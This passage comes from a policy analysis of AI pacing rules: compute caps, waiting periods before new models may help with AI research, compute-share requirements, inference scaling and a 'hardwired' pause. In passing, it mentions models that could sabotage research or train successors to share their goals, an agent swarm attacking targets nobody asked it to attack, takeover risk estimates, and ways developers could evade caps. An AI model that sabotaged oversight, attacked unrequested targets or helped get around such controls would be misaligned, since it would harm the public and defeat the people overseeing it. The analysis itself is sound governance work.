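That calculation assumes that researchers would still have found the transformer under the cap. This seems safe for the transformer, since its advantage shows in very small experiments and its developers needed only 4 × 10^19 FLOP. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods may look useless or even harmful in small experiments and help only in large ones. A cap could keep such methods undiscovered indefinitely, and we can't tell how many there are from a catalog of past successes.

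Nobody knows whether future gains will depend on scale as much as past ones did. Gundlach and colleagues show why the historical rate is a poor guide. If a developer keeps enlarging transformers that use a mixture of experts (a design in which only part of the network works on each token), their advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. The measured rate of algorithmic progress for the same models can therefore be rapid or zero, depending on the baseline. For a cap that starts today, the relevant baseline is today's best methods, and there is little public evidence on how improvements over those methods change with scale.

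### Whether AI labor can replace compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that compute is the only thing that limits research. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips. If AI systems working as researchers can replace experiments, a cap will slow progress much less than the model predicts.

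In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines the case that they can't. Critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion often borrow a formula that economists use for output from labor and capital. Applied to AI research, with K for compute, L for research labor and equal weights on both, it is:

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

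The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows without limit, and the speed approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) × K. At ρ = −0.4, an estimate for American manufacturing, unlimited AI labor could make progress at most about 6 times as fast as today. The ceiling is 32 times today's speed at ρ = −0.2 and about 1,000 times at ρ = −0.1. If ρ is zero, there is no ceiling.

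These differences in ρ greatly affect how long research takes under a cap on research compute. In the version of the running example where β is 1 and experimental compute stays fixed, even a developer with unlimited AI labor from the first day would need about 140 years to reach the milestone at ρ = −0.4, 25 years at ρ = −0.2, and nine months at ρ = −0.1.

Davidson expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, closer to zero than most economic estimates. Those estimates usually come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labor by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. And researchers who lack the compute for one approach can switch to another that needs less, as firms do over longer periods.

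Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, not compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so the limit on experiments rises as research advances. One objection is that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Davidson replies that these became scarcer over a decade in which training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. A cap on training runs alone would make them more plentiful, because the largest legal run would stay the same size while labs kept buying chips.

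This argument is a good reason to doubt a fixed ceiling, but it can't simply be added to Whitfill and colleagues' model, because their estimate of λ/β already includes some of this effect. It comes from past data, in which better algorithms were already reducing the compute that experiments needed. Davidson's numbers also depend on the assumption that today's mix of labor and compute is balanced. Extra labor will help less than the formula suggests if labs are already short of compute, and more if they are short of researchers.

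Overall, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by a factor of 100,000 or more within a year, despite compute bottlenecks. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, give a higher chance to a smaller jump. They estimate a chance of about 60% that software alone will compress more than three years of progress into less than one once AI can do all AI research.

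Cunningham and colleagues take another route in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask how much a more capable model must help research for progress to speed up by itself with no growth in compute or staff. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The condition multiplies three numbers:

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

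They set the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so each additional point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. To estimate the actual increase, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high, which would put the true increase even further below 15%.

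On those numbers, progress would still slow over time under a freeze on research compute. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful for research, and the latest models may already contribute more per point. If the gain passed 15%, progress could accelerate even under a complete freeze, and the bottom rows of the table above would no longer apply.

This debate still lacks experimental evidence. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill called for experiments to settle it, because Whitfill and Wu's study of past spending had been inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and compute, then compare their results. That would be expensive, so a cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

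### The speed-up measured in 2026

The best evidence so far is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the more precise result that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

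This is hard to reconcile with the simple form of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which capability growth can speed up only if compute growth does. METR was confident that training compute had not been growing faster. Its statement doesn't rule out a faster rise in experimental compute, which could make the model consistent with the change. But METR attributed most of the change to AI's help with research, which the simple form leaves out.

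The version with labor does better. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculated that this increase makes researchers √8, or about 2.8, times as productive if they used to spend half their time coding. If AI mostly speeds up the less important code, the figure is between 2.3 and 2.7. He also warns that the new code may be wordier and worth less per line, and some of his colleagues disagree with the analysis.

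With a weight of 0.67 on labor, making researchers 2.8 times as productive doubles research effort. In the running example, that would double the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress and make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, since compute keeps growing at its old rate. This is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but below its central estimate. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier estimate from 2026, suggested that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. The same arithmetic gives nearly the same figure for overall progress. It also included a guess that the speed-up was much smaller at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic, because Google DeepMind's models were worse at coding and research. Anthropic's rate therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate for the whole industry.

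METR's evidence has several weaknesses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees using the newest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

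METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This doesn't settle the question about caps, because METR said it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and had no confidence in the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

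More importantly, the speed-up happened while Anthropic's compute was growing, so it is good evidence that AI can add to the work of human researchers who have plenty of chips, but much weaker evidence that AI can replace experiments when chips are scarce. Most of the help also came from AI assisting people, and METR expects fully autonomous contributions to matter more soon.

The labor version of the model shows roughly how much extra research labor would be needed to make up for a freeze on experimental compute. To keep A growing 3.5-fold a year with no growth in experiments, effective research labor would have to grow about sevenfold a year. If staff grow 1.6-fold, AI would have to make each researcher 4.5 times as productive each year as the year before. Anthropic's polls suggest a similar pace, since the 12-fold figure was double what employees had reported a few months earlier, but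 the polls aren't reliable. The calculation also assumes that ρ is zero, which means there is no limit to how much extra labor can speed up research.

AI systems that do research need chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A freeze on research compute that included this use would force labs to choose between running experiments and running AI researchers, while a freeze that covered only experiments would let them run more AI researchers on any other chips they had.

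A cap that covers only training runs, like the one in the running example, gives little reason to lower g for lost experiments. The main exception is that some improvements may appear only above 10^27 FLOP, but the growing help from AI could easily outweigh this. Halving the logarithmic rate, which puts the milestone at 11 years, is a more reasonable central case for a rule that also halves the growth of research compute. A complete freeze could delay the milestone much longer, but probably only while AI remains a poor replacement for experiments, and the events of 2026 make it risky for a government to count on that.

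## Converting pacing rules into months of delay

To convert a pacing rule into months of delay, an analyst estimates when a milestone would arrive with the rule and without it, and takes the difference. These estimates require a model of how quickly AI is speeding up its own development. The formulas for a cap don't apply, because a pacing rule sets no maximum size for a training run.

### The AI Futures Model

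The main public estimates all come from one simulation, so their reliability depends on it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates an AI company's progress from current systems to superintelligence. Its inputs are forecasts of the company's compute and staff, the trend in METR's time horizons, and parameters for how research works. The modelers extrapolate the time-horizon trend to the point where they guess AI could do all of the company's coding, and infer how much effective compute that would take. They run the simulation many times with different parameter values.

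Four of the model's milestones matter here:

- An Automated Coder can replace the company's entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all AI research, with judgment as good as the best human researcher's.
- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

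Until the first milestone, AI speeds up research mainly by writing code. After that, it does so mainly through research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. More help with coding matters less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Progress then depends mostly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability can take less time than the last. Otherwise, progress may gradually stall until the company gets more compute.

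With the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the developers, chose in December 2025, the simulated chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was 26% in under a year and 43% in under three. His own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the simulation leaves out automated chip production. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of the parameter values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. It also calls the conversion from research skill to general ability very rough, so the results for TED-AI and ASI are less reliable than those for SAR.

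In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa criticizes the model's complexity. He counts 33 parameters and finds that one of them, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His own version has eight parameters. The two that matter most are how fast ideas get harder to find and how readily gains in capability turn into automated research. The split between labor and compute matters little, because both grow quickly.

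Kwa's objection applies more to the model's dates than to its estimates of delay. A rule that starts once an Automated Coder exists has much the same effect whether the coder arrives in 2028 or 2049, if research then speeds up in the same way. But his simpler version of the model can't be used to confirm the delay estimates, since it leaves out research taste, and he says it shouldn't be used to model what happens after AI has taken over AI research.

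The forecast dates have also moved much earlier. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project thought even SAR, a later milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of that somewhat below 50%.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes that the American government regulate how AI companies divide their compute. At least 70% would go to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that the company publishes. That leaves at most 5% for everything that makes models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI researchers.

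Publication is meant to spare regulators from judging which research counts as safety, since most research mixes safety with capabilities. A company that used the 25% to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor. Companies could keep some code secret with auditors' approval, for example if it would reveal a model's architecture. The project would start the share at about 5% and raise it only after adjusting the rules until the research seemed to improve safety without improving capabilities too much.

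A company could get around the customer share by selling compute to a customer that generates training data and sends it back. The proposal would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and auditors with access to internal systems would check compliance.

The project modeled these shares as starting at the Automated Coder. It also assumed that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, so companies would in effect have 10% for capabilities. OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and development in 2025, so the rule would be a fivefold cut for a company like that.

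The running example gives a rough idea of the delay. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, a fivefold cut leaves it with the research compute it would otherwise have had 14 months earlier:

ln(5) ÷ ln(4) = 1.16 years

If progress depends only on compute, as in the simple form of Whitfill and colleagues' model, the milestone slips by about the same amount, from 2.6 years to 3.8 years. With no help from the safety research, the cut would be tenfold and the delay would be about 20 months. A developer could shorten the delay, at least for a while, by protecting its largest training run and cutting experiments more deeply.

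The cut happens only once. Research compute then grows fourfold a year again, so the developer stays about 14 months behind its old path but doesn't fall much further behind. The government would have to keep lowering the share to add more delay.

The AI Futures Project sees a related weakness in its own proposal, because a constant share adds most of the delay at fairly low levels of capability. The group would prefer the delay to come later, when mistakes are more dangerous and smarter AI systems could help with alignment and governance.

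A simple case shows why the time comes early. Suppose a developer has just trained the first of six models. Each helps build the next, and the sixth helps build a superintelligence. Every step takes the same amount of research, but each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the model before it. If the whole sequence takes 18 months, the first step takes 200 days and the last only 26. (The numbers are invented, although the project also uses 18 months as an example of the time from an Automated Coder to TED-AI at full speed.)

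A rule that slows research by a constant factor lengthens every step by the same proportion, so about 61% of the added time falls in the first two steps and 12% in the last two.

The project's August post also describes two rules at opposite ends of the range. The first sets the customer share at 100%, which would amount to a pause because companies could do no frontier training. Human researchers could still make models cheaper to run, and companies might stockpile training data beforehand. The second limits risk itself, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. Nobody can convert such a limit into months of delay in advance, because the delay depends on what the assessors find. In August the project called the risk limit its best guess at the ideal system, but by December Lifland was arguing for limits on research compute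 instead.

### Keeping new models out of AI research

As an alternative to compute shares, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would also usually get a model before the developer's researchers could use it.

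Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a milder version. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

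In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Model to estimate that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives results for earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays SAR by a median of about two months and TED-AI by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These results fit well with Gould and Bostock's figures, but both come from the same model, so the agreement helps check the arithmetic but provides little evidence that the model is right.

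Lifland's simulation also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of updates, none significant by itself, and use each one immediately. The real delay would then be shorter than the modeled one.

### Why the delay is not the wait times the number of models

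A simple way to estimate the total delay is to multiply the wait per model generation by the number of generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude will lead to an AI that Anthropic can't stop. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He meant this as a generous estimate, since it assumes that no progress happens during the waits, and it is more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock found.

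The main reason for the difference is that research continues during the wait, using the previous model. What the developer loses is only the advantage of the new model over the old one:

delay per model = wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new model)

In the six-model case, researchers work two-thirds as fast with the old model as with the new one. In 60 days with the old model, they do work that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 20 days.

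These losses add up. A developer that finishes the second model 20 days late starts the third 20 days late, then loses another 20 days waiting to use the second. Over six models, the total delay would be 120 days.

The total comes out slightly lower than that, because the waits begin to overlap. Late in the sequence, research is so fast that the developer finishes a new model before it may use the previous one. Two models are then waiting at the same time, and the same days count toward both waits. With a 60-day wait, this reduces the total from 120 days to 113. With longer waits, the overlap matters much more:

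| Wait | Six times the wait | Delay in the six-model case |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 113 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 163 days |
| 9 months | 54 months | 13 months |

The six-model case gives somewhat shorter delays than the 37 and 126 days from the AI Futures Model, but in both, the delay grows less than proportionally with the wait. Gould and Bostock's longer wait is 4.3 times the shorter one, but it makes the delay in the AI Futures Model only 3.4 times as long.

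The number of models turns out to matter surprisingly little. If the developer reached superintelligence in twelve small steps instead of six large ones, it would wait twice as often but lose about half as much each time. When the wait is short and improvements come in many small steps, the total approaches:

delay ≈ wait × ln(final research speed ÷ initial research speed)

Over the six models, research becomes 11.4 times as fast, so with small enough steps a 14-day wait would cause a delay of 34 days. For the delay to reach Gould and Bostock's 37 days, AI would have to make research about 14 times as fast between the start of the rule and superintelligence. A much smaller speed-up would mean a shorter delay. If each of the six models made research only 5% faster, a 60-day wait would add about three days per model.

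Waiting rules are unusual in that their effect is small if AI contributes little to AI research and grows as AI contributes more. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid can accept such a rule, because they would expect it to have little effect.

Waiting rules also add their delay later in the sequence than compute shares do. Under a nine-month rule, the first of the six steps takes about 1.5 times as long as before and the last takes three times as long, because by then a nine-month-old model is several generations behind. The last two steps get about 26% of the added time, compared with 12% under a constant slowdown of the same total length. The AI Futures Project also found in its modeling that the nine-month rule led to faster progress at low capability and slower progress at high capability than the compute shares did.

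### Anthropic's six-week training delay

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work.

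In the AI Futures Model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but a 14-day wait would still postpone TED-AI by far longer, four weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

A company would lose two and a half days if its research ran 6% slower for six weeks (2.5 ÷ 42). By the formula for waiting rules, it would lose 14 days in the six-model case if it got a new model 42 days late. Lifland's lower figure rests mainly on the assumption that the rest of Anthropic's research and development carries on. Its researchers can keep improving current models through post-training and run experiments on the chips that the training run would have used. They can also apply whatever they discover in those six weeks to the January run, so the resulting model should be better than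 one started in November. Under a waiting rule, by contrast, the new model is already finished and doesn't improve during the delay.

The delay also happens only once. If Anthropic's higher security standards delayed each of the next six runs by the same amount, the total delay would be two to three weeks instead of two to three days.

The true delay could be larger for several other reasons. If experiments stopped along with pretraining, it would be closer to the full six weeks. The staff transfers could matter more than the late run, since dozens of technical employees had already moved from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and some of them may stay in safety work long after January. A late run also sets a company back further when pretraining is improving quickly, as OpenAI's loss data suggest it has been since early 2026, at least at that company.

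Amodei considers six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. That seems fair for release dates. But if Lifland's estimate is even roughly right, the delay sets back Anthropic's research much less than its releases, so it hurts the company less and helps safety less than one would expect from six weeks.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models at the same time. A pause on release alone would leave its researchers free to use those models. But according to Scripps News, Amodei wrote of costly delays in launching models internally, so the company's research may have slowed somewhat too.

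### Whether a few months would be enough

The case for pacing depends on what people do with the time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to work on alignment. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these problems, so researchers can learn from them.

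Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

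Gould and Bostock leave open whether a year or two would be enough, but they object that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't gain that much time. The modeled numbers seem to support them. A 90-day wait, the top of his range, delays TED-AI by about five months. In the six-model case, a one-year delay requires a wait of about eight months, close to the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested in August. Amodei could answer that 60 to 90 days is only a starting point and that an agency could extend it, but the agency would have to roughly triple the longest wait he names to reach the low end of his goal.

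Lifland thinks even a year or two is far too short to make the risk very small. He expects that to take many years, because nobody is very close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

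The AI Futures Project's own figures give some support to both sides. Its August post supposes, for illustration, that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of AI taking over irreversibly, and that American regulation could reduce this to about 40%. The project thinks domestic rules can produce a delay of about a year at most. If these numbers are roughly right, a year is very valuable, as Amodei says, but the remaining risk is still enormous.

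Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop the car rather than choose a better speed. He also objects to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the 60- to 90-day wait unless its competitors do the same, because he thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Lifland is more positive about the 14 days. He calls their effect non-negligible and thinks Anthropic will learn something from practicing. That seems reasonable, since a government could hardly enforce an eight-month wait if no company had ever tried a shorter one.

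## Counting the computing that a training cap leaves free

A developer barred from using its chips for larger training runs can use them for inference instead. It can have a model reason longer about one problem, run more copies at once, or use the model's output to train its successor. Existing law mostly doesn't cover these uses, although the EU counts synthetic data generation toward a model's compute total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the thresholds in the European Union, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging rules impose no duties related to inference.

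### How far reasoning can replace training

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, draws on two earlier studies to estimate that ten times as much inference compute on a task often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining compute. His rule of thumb takes a value in between:

equivalent training compute = training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

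By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 10,000 times as much inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Ord wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled near the scale of GPT-4. That premise is out of date, but a legal cap on training compute would create the situation he analyzed, in which training compute is fixed and inference compute keeps growing.

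The rule can't hold indefinitely. Ord notes that many ways of using more inference reach a plateau, where further compute adds nothing until researchers find a better method. A GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference would probably waste most of it. But the point where gains stop has been rising. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, without leveling off, though the two models also differed in training, so inference doesn't explain the whole gain. Extra reasoning helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time, and much less with those people answer by intuition.

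AI Central's *Tools For The Job* reports that requests to reasoning models and agents now routinely generate tens of thousands of tokens, compared with a few hundred for early chatbots. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* describes an extreme case, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpoge, which at first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Even at ten tokens a line, the first version came to 174 million tokens, thousands of times the output of an ordinary long request.

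So a model can make good use of an enormous amount of output when a computer checks the result. The proof is weak evidence about the exchange rate between inference and training, though, because measuring that rate requires testing models with different amounts of training on the same problems. The studies behind Ord's 0.7 date from 2021 and 2023, before reasoning models, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

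In the running example, suppose the developer uses I times as much inference per task as the milestone's 10^30 FLOP assumes. The time to the milestone under the cap becomes:

years to the milestone = ln(R ÷ (C × I^0.7)) ÷ ln(g)

| Increase in inference per task (I) | Years without the cap | Years with the cap | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
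| 100 times | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 times | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The table assumes that the developer would increase inference equally with and without the cap. If the developer increased inference a hundredfold only because the cap kept it from training a larger model, the milestone would arrive at 2.9 years with the cap and 2.6 without it, a delay of only about four months. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since developers already scale up inference without a cap. An analyst who estimates g from benchmark scores, which already reflect longer reasoning, should choose a smaller I to avoid counting the same gain twice.

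### What a fixed stock of chips buys

Suppose a developer has 1 million H100-equivalents, and its model uses 300 billion parameters for each token. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^11 FLOP here. Utilization might be only 10%, because chips that generate tokens one at a time spend much of their time waiting for memory. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, then:

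copies = (chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second)

Each chip supports about 3.3 copies. The gain from moving chips to inference depends on how many already run inference. OpenAI's 2025 split between training and inference was roughly even. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) reports that Positron AI, which sells inference servers, puts inference at two-thirds of AI workloads. Positron has an interest in a high figure, but its estimate serves as a second case.

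| What moves to inference | Chips moved | Copies before | Copies after | Or reasoning per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs only, from a half-and-half split | 48,000 | 1.7 million | 1.8 million | 1.1 times |
| All research and training, from a half-and-half split | 500,000 | 1.7 million | 3.3 million | 2 times |
| All research and training, if inference already has two-thirds | 333,000 | 2.2 million | 3.3 million | 1.5 times |

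(The top row uses Denain and Wu's 9.6% for final runs' share of research spending, as if chips followed spending.)

These gains are small. Doubling the reasoning on every task is equivalent to using 1.6 times the training compute, a gain that algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year provides in under five months. But the developer doesn't have to spread the chips evenly. If it gave its 500,000 freed chips to tasks that had been using 500, those tasks would get about a thousand times as much inference. By Ord's rule, that is equivalent to about 125 times the training compute, unless performance plateaus first. A training cap therefore leaves much more room for progress on a few chosen problems than for improving every answer a chatbot gives.

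Assuming a fixed stock of computing also understates the effect over time. In the running example, the cap frees nothing on the first day, because the largest run is already at the limit. It later frees the computing that would have gone to larger training runs. After two years, the developer would have wanted a run of 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP but may use only 10^27. The chips for the difference, about 5.8 million H100s for 100 days, could instead run 19 million copies of the model.

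Running more copies and reasoning for longer both draw on the same chips, so if each task takes 100 times as much reasoning, the chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord points out that this would soften the initial impact of the first human-level systems, which might cost more to run than people cost to employ. Researchers could then study these systems before they spread through the economy.

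### Turning output into training data

A developer can have a model reason at length on many problems, keep the best answers, and train the next model to produce them without the long reasoning. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system from 2017. Its network suggested moves, and a search that called the network thousands of times found better ones. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network then guided a stronger search, and the cycle repeated.

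The running example's cap doesn't count compute used to generate synthetic data, so a developer could repeat this cycle with a new 10^27 FLOP model each time and generate as much data as its chips allowed. Better data counts as algorithmic progress, so the effect belongs in g. Its size is hard to predict because most fields have no way to check results as clearly as the rules of Go or a mathematical proof checker do, and a model trained on its predecessor's output may also learn the predecessor's mistakes. The MIRI draft's separate limit on post-training would restrict the cycle for existing models.

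### Aguirre's limit on the running system

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would limit both the training and the running of AI systems. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the compute behind any AI output and a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a system runs, both of which governments could adjust. Aguirre wants limits that inspectors can measure and that leave little room for argument, and he calls total compute a very imperfect but verifiable stand-in for capability. No system had reached the training cap when he wrote in 2025. He doesn't derive either number from a level of danger.

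The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* close the gap for synthetic data by counting every computation that could have changed an output, including the training of any larger model that supplied data. The tracing stops where a person has significantly changed the input, and trial models that a person rejected don't count. A developer might exploit the first exception by having staff edit generated data, so regulators would need to define a significant change.

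GPT-6 Astra's training run probably used close to 10^27 FLOP, so the training cap would allow models roughly as large as today's largest, but not much larger. The rate cap is looser than it may sound, because it equals the top speed of 100,000 H100s, which could run about 330,000 copies of the example's model by the formula above. Aguirre counts computations together if they affect one another, so hundreds of thousands of agents sharing their work would be one system. Copies answering unrelated customers would seem to count separately, so the cap wouldn't limit how many people use a model.

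A system running at the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the 10^27 FLOP limit in 116 days. The chapter applies the 10^27 limit to all the computing behind an output, including the reasoning, so a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP could use another 10^26 on an answer, or about 12 days at full speed. The table of prohibited systems in the appendixes applies the limit only to training, in which case the reasoning could continue indefinitely. Even the stricter version permits billions of times as much reasoning as an ordinary long request uses, so these caps would do little to stop the inference scaling that Ord describes.

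Aguirre mostly concedes this. He proposes caps to prevent runaway superintelligence, and he expects that they wouldn't stop human-level AI from causing serious disruption unless they were quite low. He relies on licensing to address that disruption, along with strict legal liability for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous.

Enforcement would rely on the chips themselves. Clusters faster than 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing, and each chip could connect only to chips on an approved list. Aguirre expects enforcement to get harder as hardware improves, because the same limits will apply to ever smaller clusters.

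### The hardwired pause

Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere took nearly the opposite approach in an October 2026 working paper. They propose stopping frontier training by changing which chips exist, while leaving inference on approved models free to grow. Krueger, one of the paper's 26 authors, calls the plan a "hardwired" pause in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026).

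Under a hardwired pause, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and make inference-only chips instead. Governments would register the existing training-capable chips, check that nobody was training frontier models on them, and phase them out as replacements arrived. During an ordinary pause, companies keep adding training-capable chips. In Gan's model, this lets a country that secretly resumes training reach the frozen frontier sooner. The hardwired pause would remove this advantage and most of the overhang.

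Inference-only chips are plausible because training and inference differ enough. During training, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. During inference, separate copies of a model can answer customers independently. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with two of the authors, says that inference-only chips would restrict operations that training needs, and could block any model that had not passed safety standards.

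The startup Taalas already sells something close to this. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes its HC1 chip, which has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B permanently etched into it. Taalas claims the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200. The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, two of the scarcest inputs to AI hardware, so switching to such chips could let inference grow faster than it does now. A frontier model would be much harder to etch, because a trillion parameters would take 125 chips at the HC1's density. The HC1 also accepts adapters, small sets of extra weights that customers can fine-tune, so regulators would have to decide whether an approved model with a new adapter was still approved.

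Chips that are merely worse at training wouldn't be enough. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* describes how American export controls aimed at training still let China buy Nvidia's H20, which was well suited to inference but could also train models. Even chips that can only run inference might help a cheater. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are inference, so the legal chips could produce them while a smaller hidden stock of training chips updated the weights.

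### Whether the pause could last a decade

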